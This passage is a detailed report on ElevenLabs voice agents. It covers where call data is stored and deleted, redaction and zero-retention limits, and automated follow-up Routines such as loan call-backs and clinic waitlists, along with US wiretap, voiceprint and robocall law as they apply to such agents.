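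The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, defines a voice assistant in its *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021) as a service that understands voice commands and carries them out or passes them to other systems. A phone agent fits that definition, although the guidelines' examples are mainly phones, tablets and smart speakers. The board considers it incompatible with storage limitation to keep data until a user asks for its deletion, so a European business that chose the -1 setting would need an unusually good reason. Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, adds in *EDPB ADOPTS GUIDELINES ON VIRTUAL VOICE ASSISTANTS* (2021) that assistants can be particularly intrusive because people have them in private places. Her internet provider's agent is less intrusive than a smart speaker because it isn't listening at home all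 day, but a record that grows over years raises a similar concern.

### Where the copies are and who can delete them

| Copy | Who controls it | What the suppliers have documented |
|---|---|---|
| Audio and transcript | The provider, through its ElevenLabs settings | Two years by default, and 30 days in this example |
| Memory record | Presumably the provider | ElevenLabs has published no retention or deletion terms |
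| CRM entry | The provider | The provider's own rules apply |
| Webhook recipients | Whoever runs the receiving system | ElevenLabs' retention settings cover ElevenLabs' own history |
| Outside memory service | The provider, through the service | Mem0 and Zep let a business delete what they store |
| Language-model provider | The model company, under its contract with ElevenLabs or the business | OpenAI removes API data after 30 days, with legal exceptions |
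| Backups | ElevenLabs | They expire up to 30 days after deletion |
| Model fine-tuned on calls | Not disclosed | ElevenLabs has published no terms for the planned service |

The provider has to find all of the customer's data before deleting it, including any second history that ElevenAgents lists under another of her IDs. The CRM is harder to clear because it may mix entries the provider can keep, such as "Pay by 1 March", with details it should delete, such as "knee op, be nice" typed by a clerk in a notes field.

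Webhooks are easy to forget because they work in the background. The provider may use one to send each transcript to its own server, which passes it to an analytics tool and a shared folder for training staff. Phonic warns that when a business sends conversations to its own storage, that storage's rules determine how long the copies last. The same is true of anything ElevenLabs has already delivered, so the provider needs a list of every system that receives data from its calls.

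The outside memory services Mem0 and Zep both keep expired facts in storage, so the provider has to call the service's delete function to erase the record of the surgery. The record could still reappear the next day if a nightly job writes facts from the CRM back into the memory service.

For the language model, the provider usually depends on a contract it hasn't signed. ElevenLabs says it has agreements with every model company that forbid training on its clients' content. OpenAI's *Data processing addendum* requires OpenAI to return or delete data on instruction after a contract ends, unless the law requires otherwise. That doesn't help a caller who wants her data erased while the contract is still running, so the ordinary 30-day period matters more to her.

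A single supplier can also hold several copies of the customer's data. Google Cloud's *Conversation history* lists two databases for conversations with its agents, plus caches that last 30 minutes and an hour. ElevenLabs warns that when a business deletes generated audio and its text, debugging and moderation logs may still contain related data. If ElevenLabs erased her data and later restored its systems from an older backup, it would have to delete the data again.

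If the provider left ElevenLabs, its plan would determine whether and when its data was deleted. ElevenLabs deletes an enterprise client's content within 30 days of the contract's end, apart from backups and anything the law requires it to keep. For other plans, it reserves the right to delete content after 180 days of inactivity but has no obligation to do so. A small business that abandons an agent could therefore leave its callers' data with ElevenLabs for a long time.

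### Redaction

The provider could also have removed the mention of surgery before storing the transcript. On 23 February 2026, ElevenLabs (2026) added a feature that redacts chosen types of sensitive information. According to ElevenLabs' *Conversation history redaction*, the software scans the finished conversation, replaces each detected item with a placeholder in the transcript and a bleep in the recording, and then stores the result. "I had knee surgery in January" might become "I had [MEDICAL_PROCEDURE] in [DATE_INTERVAL]". Only enterprise clients can use the feature.

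Detection isn't perfect, and it works better with fewer types of information selected, so selecting every type could be counterproductive. Webhooks carry the redacted version too, but ElevenLabs says its administrators may still have access to internal logs with the original data. If detection fails altogether, the software stores nothing.

Redaction could conflict with Memory. The software can remove street addresses, months, languages and marital status, which are the kind of details that make a memory record useful. If Memory reads the redacted transcript, a phone company that removes addresses and dates might get "Moving to [LOCATION_ADDRESS] in [DATE_INTERVAL]", which would be of little use to its agent. If Memory reads the original, the surgery could enter the record even though the provider has removed it from the transcript. ElevenLabs hasn't explained which version Memory will use.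 For the woman in Dublin, the best arrangement would be a separate filter on the memory record that blocks health details but allows addresses.

### Zero Retention Mode and its limits

Under the stricter *Zero Retention Mode (per-agent)*, ElevenLabs stores no call recordings after a call, and no transcripts or call data that contain personally identifiable information. The business can switch it on for one agent or have it apply to the whole workspace.

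The mode has several restrictions:

- It is for enterprise clients, and ElevenLabs can refuse it for uses it considers high-risk.
- It covers traffic through the API. It doesn't cover anything that staff do in the web interface, or what they paste into a support ticket.
- ElevenLabs can't investigate faults as easily, because it has few logs to look at.
- Agents can't connect to outside tools through MCP, a widely used standard for such connections.

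It also limits the choice of language model. At the end of November 2026, the list of permitted models in ElevenLabs' *HIPAA* included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but no GPT-6 or Gemini 4 model. Ordinary agents could already use GPT-6.2 Astra. Some model companies insist on keeping data. Anthropic requires 30-day retention for a group of models that includes Claude Fable 5, which may explain why Fable isn't on the list. With ElevenLabs' permission, a business can connect another model under its own contract.

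Zero Retention Mode also applies only to data that ElevenLabs holds. A business that wants to know what happened on a call has to receive the data through a post-call webhook, and its own server may then keep the transcript for years. If the internet provider had used this mode, ElevenLabs would have had fewer places to erase the woman's data from, but the provider might still have held everything.

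ElevenLabs has not said whether Memory will work in Zero Retention Mode. The two seem incompatible if ElevenLabs stores the memory record, since the mode is meant to leave no personal data behind after a call and Memory needs some for the next one. ElevenLabs might make Memory unavailable in the mode, as it does with voice cloning, because it has to store the clone, and with saving songs for later editing in its music service. Alternatively, it could keep the record on the business's own server, as developers who build their own memory already can. The business would then have to secure and delete the record itself.

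### Six years for HIPAA

ElevenLabs gives American healthcare clients conflicting instructions. Its documentation recommends in two places that they keep records for at least six years to comply with the health privacy law HIPAA, and in one of those places it also recommends saving the audio. But ElevenLabs allows an agent to handle protected health information only if the client has signed a special agreement and switched on Zero Retention Mode, under which ElevenLabs keeps neither the audio nor the transcript.

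The six-year advice also appears to misread the law. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) states in *Since the HIPAA Privacy Rule protects a decedent’s health information*, an answer to a question about patients who have died, that the Privacy Rule has no retention requirement for medical records and that clinics may destroy them when state or other law permits. HHS also states in *Do the HIPAA Rules require a CSP to maintain ePHI* that a supplier such as ElevenLabs generally doesn't have to keep electronic health information after it stops serving a clinic.

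The figure probably comes from a different rule. Accountable's *How Long to Keep Medical Records Under HIPAA*, a guide from a compliance company, lists six years for HIPAA documentation, meaning policies, procedures, training records and agreements with suppliers. Steiner, a specialist quoted in *HIPAA Records Retention*, explains that some organizations simplify their rules by keeping medical and HIPAA records for the same length of time, which leads people to think HIPAA requires it for both. He adds that most state laws set six or seven years for medical records, so a clinic that followed ElevenLabs' advice might keep them for the right number of years, even though the requirement comes from state law and not HIPAA.

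A clinic should therefore look up its state's rule and put what it needs from a call into its own patient record. It doesn't have to keep recordings of appointment changes for six years.

### Training on customers' calls

ElevenLabs uses some of its users' data to improve its audio models. It says it doesn't train on enterprise clients' data except where necessary to provide their service. For everyone else, this use continues until they opt out in their account settings. ElevenLabs' *Privacy Policy*, updated on 24 November 2026, adds that opting out affects training only from then on, so a business that opted out on 6 April would be too late to exclude a call from 10 February.

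The woman in Dublin has no ElevenLabs account, so she has no setting to turn off training on her data. The privacy policy doesn't cover people who talk to another company's agent, and leaves their data to the contract between that company and ElevenLabs. If her provider is an enterprise client, ElevenLabs doesn't train on her data by default. If it is a small company on a standard plan, her position is less clear, because the default suggests that ElevenLabs may train on the company's data, while the data processing addendum limits ElevenLabs to the company's documented instructions. If ElevenLabs did use her voice to improve its own products, it would probably be a controller for that use under the GDPR, because the purpose would be its own, and would have its own duty to respond to her request.

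Fine-tuning for a single business is different because the business would request it. Murphy writes that companies will be able to supply data from live deployments, choose a measure such as customer satisfaction, and keep improving their models with each new interaction. That data could easily include the woman's call.

Deleting the call afterwards wouldn't undo the training. For music fine-tuning, ElevenLabs keeps the training data for 30 days but keeps the trained model after that. It hasn't said whether the same rule will apply to the language and voice models it plans to fine-tune. A model trained on thousands of calls is unlikely to mention one caller's knee, but language models sometimes reproduce rare passages from their training data, which would matter if a passage contained a caller's name and diagnosis.

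The provider could retrain the model without the customer's call, but that is expensive for one request. It is cheaper to remove names and health details before training, and to leave out calls from people who have objected. The provider should also record which calls went into which version of the model. Otherwise, if it updates the model continuously, it won't be able to tell her whether her call was used.

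### How long a business should keep its calls

Businesses have several reasons to keep calls for a long time. Phonic recommends indefinite retention while a business is still adjusting its agent, so that staff can review old conversations, test them against new criteria and trace faults. A fault that affects one call in 10,000 may take months to show a pattern. The provider may also want to prove what its agent agreed to, and in Ireland a customer generally has six years to sue over a contract. Memory adds a commercial reason, because a record that lasts 30 days is no use to an insurer whose customers call once a year.

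But most of these reasons don't require keeping the whole conversation. LiveKit considers 30 days enough for its debugging tool. Staff can review an agent's behavior in redacted transcripts, and in a billing dispute the provider needs the agreed payment date more than details of the operation. Long retention also makes other failures worse, since a caller who gets past the identity check can hear personal details from five years of conversations instead of one month.

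Old memories can make an agent perform worse. *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a test in which facts changed after the agent had stored them. An agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21, while one with no memory scored 0.31. The test was designed to be hard on old memories, and most of what a customer tells a company doesn't reverse. But Bronsdon also quotes a survey of 435 papers which found that researchers pay more attention to accumulating and retrieving memories than to discarding them, so businesses shouldn't assume their suppliers have solved this problem.

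The internet provider could reasonably keep audio for 30 days, redacted transcripts for one year, and payment agreements in its billing system for six years. Each fact in the memory record would have its own expiry date, and the software would leave out health details unless the customer explicitly agreed to their storage. The agent would then have had no reason to ask about the knee in April. Some customers would have liked the question, and the provider could let them choose to have health details stored.

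## Routines: a mortgage call-back and a cancelled clinic appointment

Routines would let ElevenAgents do work while no customer is on the line. Murphy points out that most of the follow-up to a support call happens after the call ends, often through people and tools that weren't part of the call. For example, if an agent promises a customer a quote, somebody still has to look up the price, send the email and note it in the CRM.

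He describes Routines as an "automation layer" that will run multi-step tasks before, during and after every conversation and connect to systems the business already uses. A Routine can email a report, write to a CRM or start a call. In his examples, a lender uses one to pre-screen a mortgage applicant and call them back within minutes, and a clinic uses one to remind patients of their visits and offer a canceled slot to patients on the waitlist.

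These examples don't show what starts a Routine, so many of the steps below are inferred. A reminder before a visit has to be timed, but the clinic's appointment software could handle that by sending ElevenAgents a request the day before.

### The mortgage call-back

Suppose a man calls a lender on 12 January 2027 to ask about borrowing $320,000 over 30 years. He tells the agent that he earns $6,500 a month before tax and pays $300 a month on existing debts. The agent says it will call him back shortly.

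| Step | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The first call ends at 2:10 p.m. | Inferred |
| Data read | The Routine reads the loan amount, income and debts from the call | Inferred |
| Decision | It checks them against the lender's limit | Murphy mentions pre-screening, but the limit is invented |
| Action | The agent calls back at 2:14 p.m. and books a meeting with a loan officer | Murphy mentions the call-back, but the meeting is inferred |
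| Record | The Routine writes the result to the CRM | Murphy says Routines can do this, but its place here is inferred |

Suppose the lender's limit is that debt payments, including the new mortgage, may take up at most 43% of income. The monthly payment on a loan *P* at a monthly interest rate *r* over *n* months is

*P* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

At 6.5% a year, *r* is 0.065/12 and *n* is 360, so he would pay about $2,023 a month. His other debts bring the total to $2,323, or 36% of his income, so he passes. The lender should do this calculation in ordinary code, which gives the same answer every time and is easy to audit. The lender needs the language model only to extract the figures from the conversation.

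The calculation is instant, so the agent could have given him the result during the first call. A call-back makes sense if the Routine also has to do something slower, such as fetching a credit report or finding a loan officer with a free hour.

### An old car loan in the memory record

Now suppose the same man told the lender in 2025 that he was paying $600 a month for a car. He has since paid off the loan, but his memory record still lists it, so the Routine adds the car payment to the debts he mentioned today. The total comes to $2,923 a month, or 45% of his income. That is over the limit, so the agent doesn't call.

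If the agent had mentioned the car loan during the conversation, the customer would have corrected it. A Routine that runs after the call can't check with him. He waits for a call-back that never comes and doesn't find out why, which may also be a problem under the rules on automated credit decisions.

The Routine then spreads the mistake by writing "over debt limit" to the CRM. The CRM is the primary record, so the next agent may trust that entry more than what the man says. If somebody later removes the car loan from his memory record, the CRM entry will still be there. To let somebody find that entry, the Routine would have to save the facts behind each decision along with the result.

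As with the phone subscriber's transfer, the memory should only prompt a question. The Routine would screen him on today's figures only, and the agent would call back and ask whether he still has the car loan. If the memory is outdated, he loses ten seconds; otherwise, the lender learns about a debt he forgot to mention.

### Procedures, workflows and batch calls

ElevenAgents can already perform most of these steps. ElevenLabs' *Scalable AI outbound calling*, a marketing page, advertises agents that reschedule callbacks and copy outcomes to a CRM, and doesn't mention Routines. A developer could build the mortgage example today with a post-call webhook, a server and a request to start a call. Murphy writes that Routines do their work "natively in ElevenAgents", so their main benefit may be that the business doesn't have to write and run that server.

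Procedures are easy to confuse with Routines because the names are similar. According to ElevenLabs' *Procedures*, a Procedure contains instructions for one task, such as a refund, and the agent loads it when the conversation matches its trigger. The agent can adapt the wording and order of a free-form Procedure, while a structured one runs the same steps in the same order every time. ElevenLabs recommends structured Procedures where skipping a step would have serious consequences, as in authentication or a payment.

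*Introducing Procedures in ElevenAgents* (Goodman and Waingankar, 2026) lists loan application intake as a use for Procedures, so the lender could have one for the questions in the first call. The Routine would handle the check and the call-back, because they happen after that call ends. The post still labels Procedures an alpha, but ElevenLabs made them generally available in August.

A workflow also belongs to a single conversation. ElevenLabs' *Workflows* describes it as a graph whose nodes make the agent speak, use a tool, or transfer the call. A workflow gives the business more control than a Procedure does over how the conversation branches and which language model handles each part.

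ElevenLabs' *Batch calling* lets a business upload a spreadsheet of phone numbers and have an agent call everyone on it, immediately or at a scheduled time. A clinic could use it to tell 500 patients about new opening hours. ElevenLabs also launched Campaign Manager for outbound calling on 9 November, and its name suggests a similar purpose. The mortgage call-back, by contrast, goes to one person and depends on what he has just said.

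American clinics need Zero Retention Mode for health information, and batch calling doesn't work in that mode, so they have to start each call individually. A Routine could do that, but it would need to keep a list of the people it had already called, and that list would be personal data.

### Microsoft's routines

Microsoft also has a feature called routines in Foundry, its platform for building AI agents. Li (2026) announced its general availability on 24 September in *From Chatbots to Automated Agents*. A Foundry routine can run once at a set time, repeatedly on a schedule, or when something happens in a connected system. The first supported events are GitHub issues and new messages in Microsoft Teams channels, and Microsoft plans to add more.

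A clinic could use a timer for the reminder before a visit and an event for a cancellation. Since appointment software isn't among the first event sources, the clinic might have to check its calendar on a schedule. If it checked every 15 minutes, it would notice a cancellation after 7.5 minutes on average, which is fine if the open slot is tomorrow but slow if it's in an hour. ElevenAgents may be closer to supporting such events, because ElevenLabs already has triggers for Gmail and Salesforce cases.

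Foundry queues each run and records the result. It keeps the run history in the same project as the trigger, the connections and the agent's identity. The agent needs an identity with its own permissions because no employee is logged in when a routine runs at night. A clinic could let it book appointments but not open medical notes. The run history would help a receptionist explain to a patient why the clinic called.

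Li also lists retry logic among the things a company would otherwise have to build. Retries keep a brief fault from stopping the work, but they can repeat work that has already succeeded.

### Two patients and one slot

Suppose a patient calls a dermatology clinic on Wednesday at 10 a.m. and cancels her appointment for 9:30 the next morning.

| Step | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The appointment software reports the cancellation | Inferred |
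| Data read | The Routine reads the waitlist and the calendar | Murphy mentions the waitlist, but the calendar is inferred |
| Decision | It picks the patient who has waited longest and can come in the morning | Inferred |
| Action | The agent calls her and offers the slot | Murphy mentions the offer, but the phone call is inferred |
| Record | The Routine books the slot and takes her off the waitlist | Inferred |

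Calling several patients at once would fill the slot sooner, but more than one might accept. Batch calling uses up to half of the workspace's limit on simultaneous calls or 70% of the agent's limit, whichever is lower. With limits of 20 and 10, that is seven calls. If each patient independently has a 30% chance of answering and accepting, the chance that at least two accept is

1 − 0.7^7 − 7 × 0.3 × 0.7^6 ≈ 0.67

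So in two cases out of three, the clinic would have to disappoint somebody. Calling one patient at a time would take 3.3 calls on average, or about ten minutes at three minutes per call, which is fast enough for a slot the next morning.

Even then, a receptionist could give the slot to someone at the desk while the patient on the phone is checking her diary. The solution is a reservation, in which the software holds the slot before the agent offers it. It has to check that the slot is free and hold it in a single operation, because otherwise two programs could both find it free and both take it. In a database, the request might look like this:

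```sql
UPDATE slots
SET status = 'held', held_for = 'patient_88', held_until = '10:07'
WHERE slot_id = 'thu_0930' AND status = 'free';
```

If the database changes one row, the slot is held for patient 88 until 10:07. If it changes none, someone else has already taken the slot and the agent shouldn't call her. When she accepts, a similar request turns the hold into a booking if the hold is still hers. If the call drops or the software crashes, the hold expires at 10:07 and the slot becomes free again.

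The agent also shouldn't tell her she has the appointment until the calendar confirms the booking. A workflow can enforce this, because its tool nodes have separate paths for success and failure. If the booking fails, the agent can apologize and keep her place on the waitlist.

The hold has to be in the calendar the receptionists use, because they couldn't see one stored only in ElevenAgents. Releasebot's *Eleven Labs Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the company's changelog, lists Google Calendar tools, added in October, that can change or cancel any event on the connected calendar. This is far more access than the job needs. A tool that can only hold and book free slots would be safer, because the agent couldn't use it to cancel another patient's visit by mistake.

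Filling a slot can also open another. If the patient who accepts already had an appointment on 28 January, moving her to Thursday frees that slot and could start the Routine again. The next patient might free a third slot, so one cancellation could lead to a long series of calls. The clinic could prevent this by using the Routine only for slots in the next few days.

### One reminder, two calls

Suppose the Routine sends ElevenAgents a request to call a patient, and the call starts but the reply to the Routine gets lost. The Routine treats the request as failed and sends it again, so the patient gets a second call.

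Since 26 November, the ElevenAgents API has been able to return a timeout error when the service is slow, and ElevenLabs suggests retrying after a delay as one way to handle it. That is good advice for a request that only reads data, but after a timeout on a request to start a call, the clinic can't tell from the error alone whether the patient's phone has rung.

The usual remedy is to make requests idempotent, so that repeating one has no further effect. Setting an appointment's status to "confirmed" is idempotent because doing it twice leaves the same status. Starting a call isn't, but the software can make it so by attaching a key to the request, such as `reminder/thu_0930/patient_88`. The receiving system stores the key with the result of the first request. If the same key arrives again, the system returns that result instead of placing another call. The key has to be derived from the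 appointment and the patient, since a new random key for each attempt would make every retry look like a new request.

If the system that places the calls doesn't accept such keys, the clinic's server can keep its own list of them. But the server could crash between writing the key to the list and requesting the call, so the patient would get no call if it writes the key first, and might get two if it requests the call first. For a reminder, the server should request the call first, because two calls are better than none when a patient who forgets her visit wastes the slot. For a waitlist offer, it should write the key first, since the clinic can call the next person.

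ElevenLabs has fixed two sources of duplicates in its own software, according to its November changelog. WhatsApp messages that arrive twice no longer get a second reply, and webhook retries no longer deliver the same job twice. ElevenLabs also fixed a bug that left declined or missed WhatsApp calls in a batch marked as "initiated". The software now marks them as failed. Before that fix, a Routine that waited for a final status before calling the next patient would have got stuck.

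ElevenAgents can alert a business when conversations or attempts to start calls fail unusually often. These alerts probably wouldn't catch a duplicate call, because both calls succeed.

Voicemail causes similar confusion. LiveKit warns that a business that can't detect answering machines can't tell voicemail from real conversations in its call data. It may then call people it has already reached, or fail to follow up with people it hasn't. ElevenAgents can hang up when Twilio detects a machine. For a waitlist offer, hanging up is better than leaving a message, because two patients who get messages about the same slot may both call back to take it.

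### A reminder for a visit that no longer exists

Suppose a reminder call about a Friday visit is scheduled for 5 p.m., and the patient cancels online at 4:55. If the queued job contains the text of the reminder, the agent will remind her about an appointment she no longer has. She may wonder whether the cancellation went through.

To avoid this, the job should contain only the appointment's ID, and the Routine should look up the appointment's status and time immediately before dialing. This also works if she has moved the visit to Monday. The Routine should also check whether she has asked the clinic to stop calling, since ElevenLabs' *TCPA Compliance* notes that people can withdraw consent to automated calls at any time. A scheduled batch call is more likely to go wrong, because the clinic uploads the spreadsheet in advance and a later cancellation doesn't update it.

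She could still cancel while her phone is ringing, so the agent can look up the appointment again when she answers.

### When a person should approve the action

*Human-in-the-Loop on WhatsApp* (Roth, 2026) describes a simple form of human approval for Blueticks, a company that sells WhatsApp automation. When an agent reaches a step it shouldn't take alone, it sends a person a short message explaining the action and what is at stake, and acts only if the person agrees. Roth recommends this only for actions that are expensive or impossible to undo.

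By that standard, the clinic's Routine doesn't need approval to offer a free slot. If it did, and the manager was busy until the afternoon, the slot might stay empty. Canceling one patient's visit to make room for another should need approval, even though the calendar entry is easy to restore, because the patient may have made other plans before it is restored.

The lender could let the Routine call back applicants who pass, but require a loan officer's approval before it turns anyone down. The officer might then have caught the old car loan, depending on what the message to the officer contained. A busy officer who read "Debts too high, decline?" would probably agree. An officer who read that the total was 45%, including a $600 car payment mentioned in 2025, would have a reason to check.

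ElevenAgents already has an approval step for tools connected through MCP, and since August, apps built with ElevenLabs' software have been able to receive the approval requests. A Routine that runs after a call would have to send its request to an employee, because the customer is no longer there. An American clinic couldn't rely on this approval step when handling patients' health information, because it would need Zero Retention Mode, which doesn't allow MCP.

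The facts can change while the Routine waits for approval. It might prepare a decision at 12:40 that a loan officer approves at 1:30, even though the applicant called at 1:15 to correct his income. The Routine should therefore read the data again after the approval and, if anything important has changed, ask the officer again.

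## Laws on listening to callers and on automated calls

In the US, wiretap and biometric laws cover what a voice agent does with a caller's words and voice, and robocall law covers the calls the agent places.

California's wiretap law has produced the most litigation. The state's Invasion of Privacy Act, passed in 1967 to stop people from secretly tapping, overhearing or recording calls, gives people a right to sue, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 690 (Caballero)* (2026). Section 631 prohibits an outsider from reading or learning the contents of a call in transit without the consent of everyone on it. Section 632 prohibits recording a confidential call without that consent. The National Law Review puts the damages at $5,000 per violation (at that rate, 1,000 calls could cost $5 million). It also warns that a business can be liable for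 helping its supplier break the law.

### A pizza order and a call to Verizon

Eliza Taylor phoned a Domino's in Delano, California, to order a delivery. A voice thanked her for calling Domino's, and she gave it her name, address and credit card number. The voice came from ConverseNow, a company whose AI assistants take orders for more than a thousand restaurants and other stores. Taylor sued ConverseNow because nobody had told her that another company was on the line.

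ConverseNow replied that it was only a tool of Domino's and should be treated like a tape recorder. California courts don't treat a person who records their own call as an eavesdropper, since each side already knows the other is listening. But in a 1985 case, the state's supreme court allowed a man to sue someone who had secretly listened to his call at his ex-wife's request, and Taylor wanted the court to treat ConverseNow like that listener.

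On 11 August 2025, Judge Susan Illston of the Northern District of California refused to dismiss *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc.* She asked whether ConverseNow, the supplier, was capable of using the call for its own purposes. Its website advertised that its system improved by processing millions of conversations a month, and its privacy policy mentioned improving its products and advertisements. She found this enough to make ConverseNow a third party. Under this "capability" test, a plaintiff doesn't have to show that the supplier used her call, although a separate clause of section 631 also punishes actual use.

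ConverseNow also argued that it was a party to the call, because Taylor had been talking to its software. This argument is stronger for a voice agent than for software that silently analyzes a call between two people. Illston rejected it because Taylor thought she was talking to Domino's. ConverseNow also argued that a pizza order isn't confidential, but Illston pointed to the credit card details.

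At this stage a judge has to assume the facts in the complaint are true, so the ruling didn't establish that ConverseNow had broken the law. *Eavesdropping by Algorithm*, an overview published in August 2026, reports no later ruling in the case.

Misael Ambriz made a similar claim after calling Verizon. He alleged that Google had listened in through its Cloud Contact Center AI, which can talk to callers itself or help a human agent during the call, according to ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025). A judge dismissed his first complaint in June 2024 but let him amend it. On 10 February 2025, Judge Rita Lin allowed the amended case to continue. Google's terms let it train its models on call data if its client agreed. According to the National Law Review, Lin inferred from this that Google was capable of doing so, whether or not it had.

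The case was still at this stage on 10 September 2026, when MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US wiretap case* (2026) reported that Google was asking the court to dismiss a third amended complaint about the same product. The plaintiffs had argued in August that Google couldn't rely on the privacy policies of the companies they had called as proof that the plaintiffs had consented.

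### Courts that reject the capability test

Other judges ask what the supplier does with the data. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), a company called FullStory recorded what visitors did on Noom's website and let Noom replay it. The court treated FullStory as an extension of Noom because nobody alleged that FullStory had used the recordings itself. Several judges have since dismissed claims against chat suppliers for the same reason.

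Each test has a weakness. The capability test could make ordinary hosting count as wiretapping, because almost any cloud company that can read its clients' data is capable of misusing it. Judges who favor the capability test point out that section 631 already has a separate clause on use. If a supplier had to use the data before it counted as an eavesdropper, the clause against listening would add very little.

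The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, has not settled the dispute. In *Gutierrez v. Converse Inc* (2025), it ruled against a woman who had used the chat feature on a shoe company's website. According to Mayer Brown (2025), her evidence showed at most that the supplier, Salesforce, could read her messages, not that it had read them in transit. The ruling isn't binding precedent, and it is less helpful to a voice agent, which has to process the caller's words as she speaks in order to answer her.

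Defendants in federal court can also argue that a plaintiff who shows only a capability hasn't suffered a real injury. *The Collapse of Capability Theory* (2025) predicts that this argument will weaken many of the call center cases, citing an appeals ruling for Microsoft in a website tracking case. So far the argument hasn't stopped these cases. On 17 November 2025, another federal court in California adopted the capability test in *Valencia v. Invoca*, a case about call analysis software (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026, *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*).

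Suppliers have done better under the federal Wiretap Act, which generally requires only one party's consent and exempts communications providers acting in the ordinary course of business. In January 2026, a court in Illinois used that exemption to dismiss a claim over RingCentral's AI analysis of calls to dental clinics. According to Inside Class Actions, the court also said that using call data to refine the AI was at least incidental to the service. The plaintiff could still amend her complaint. The exemption may not cover a supplier that isn't a phone or messaging provider.

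California also has a rule, section 632.7, about recording calls on cell and cordless phones. On 23 June 2026, in *Guerra v. Papa John's*, a judge held that it didn't cover a call center whose staff used internet-connected computers. Loeb & Loeb's *Defeating the CIPA Call-Recording Wave* (2026), written for companies facing such claims, still recommends a clear warning at the start of the call. Plaintiffs can still sue under sections 631 and 632. Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026) confirms that the state's 2026 reform, SB 690, didn't change those sections.

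### Would a memory record change the result?

In none of these cases did the outcome depend on a record of the customer that the supplier kept from one call to the next, so the effect of Memory on such a claim can only be inferred.

A plaintiff could argue that software that picks out a house move, dates it and brings it up two months later does much more than a tape recorder. If the supplier intercepted the first call unlawfully, each later call that drew on the record might also count as using the information. The subscriber's remark on 12 February could then lead to a second claim when the software brings it up on 9 April.

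The supplier could answer that the record serves only the business the caller phoned, just as FullStory's recordings served only Noom. It could also argue that Memory writes the record after the conversation, when the words are no longer in transit. The second argument is weaker, because the speech recognition model processes those words during the call.

The contract would probably matter more than the memory record. On a standard plan, ElevenLabs' default setting allows training on a small shop's data, and a caller could quote that setting much as Taylor quoted ConverseNow's privacy policy. Opting out would help the shop under the *Graham* approach, but it might not help under the capability test unless the contract prevented ElevenLabs from using the data at all.

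Consent would avoid most of this. California's supreme court accepted in 2006 that a business may record a call if it warns the caller at the outset. But a warning that only mentions recording might not cover the supplier. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes three recent suits. In one of them, *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, a woman who called a Chipotle restaurant was told that the call would be recorded. She argues that this didn't tell her another company would keep her words and train its AI on them. No court had ruled on her argument when Bleicher and Landis wrote in October 2026.

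A phone company could have its agent open with, "You're speaking with an AI assistant supplied by ElevenLabs. We record this call and keep notes for next time." This notice takes a few seconds and covers the supplier, the recording and the memory. If the supplier also trains on calls, the notice should include that. The notice has to come before the agent asks anything, because consent given after the recording starts may be too late.

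### When a voice becomes a voiceprint

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act covers fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the retina, iris, hand or face. Before a company collects any of these, it must explain in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. It must also publish a policy for destroying the data once the purpose for collecting it is met, or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company if that comes first. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Since 2024, repeated collection from the same person counts as only one violation.

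A voiceprint is a measurement of how somebody sounds, detailed enough to identify them. A transcript contains the caller's words but not their pitch, tone or rhythm. A memory record such as "Prefers Spanish" may be sensitive next to a name, but nobody could recognize the customer's voice from it. The transcript and the memory record are therefore outside the definition, as long as neither includes a voice template. If ElevenLabs designed Memory to recognize returning customers by voice, the template would meet the definition.

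Software that tells speakers apart is harder to classify. In *Cruz v. Fireflies.AI Corp* (2025), the lawyers Werman and Frawley allege that an AI meeting assistant took Katelin Cruz's voiceprint during an online meeting on 18 November 2025, though she had no account with Fireflies and had signed nothing. They infer the voiceprint from Fireflies' advertised "Speaker Recognition" and from a transcript that attributed her words to her. Separating two voices in one meeting doesn't necessarily require a template that could identify either person later, so the case may depend on what Fireflies' software stores. Top Class Actions (2026) reported in March that a second plaintiff had brought similar claims. In April, the Workplace Privacy Report's *AI Meeting Assistants and Biometric Privacy* (2026) still described Cruz's claims as allegations.

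Plain recordings may carry some risk too. In *Delgado v. Meta*, Judge Illston, who also decided *Taylor*, refused in May 2026 to end a case about voice messages on Facebook and Messenger. Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* explains that she asked whether Meta could identify the plaintiff from her voice data, not whether it had done so. She declined to say exactly when a recording becomes a voiceprint. In July, Meta was seeking permission to appeal that question immediately, according to MLex's *Meta files reply in support of quick appeal in US case* (2026).

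The reasoning could matter to ElevenLabs because it can clone a voice from a recording and stores call recordings that a business can link to a customer ID. Cloning a voice isn't the same as identifying its owner, so this is only a possible argument. Deleting the audio early would reduce the risk and leave the memory record intact.

It is awkward for a business to get permission for voiceprints during a phone call. Illinois now accepts electronic signatures, possibly including a spoken "yes", but the explanation must still be in writing, so the agent would have to send a text or email first. Some callers have already agreed to terms. Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'* reports a case that failed in September 2026 because the user had accepted Meta's terms when he opened his account. Someone who phones a shop usually hasn't accepted any terms from the shop's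 AI supplier.

### Calls that the agent places

The main US robocall law is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire got calls that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the state's primary. On 8 February, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. A business therefore needs the recipient's consent before its agent calls a cell phone, even if the agent can hold a real conversation. The ruling doesn't affect calls that customers make to the agent.

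The Supreme Court decided in 2025 that federal trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's interpretations of this law. A court could in theory reject the AI ruling, but it would have to explain why a synthesized voice isn't artificial. Relying on a court to do so would be risky for a lender, because damages are $500 per call and up to $1,500 for willful violations.

Under the FCC's rules, the type of consent depends on the purpose of the call:

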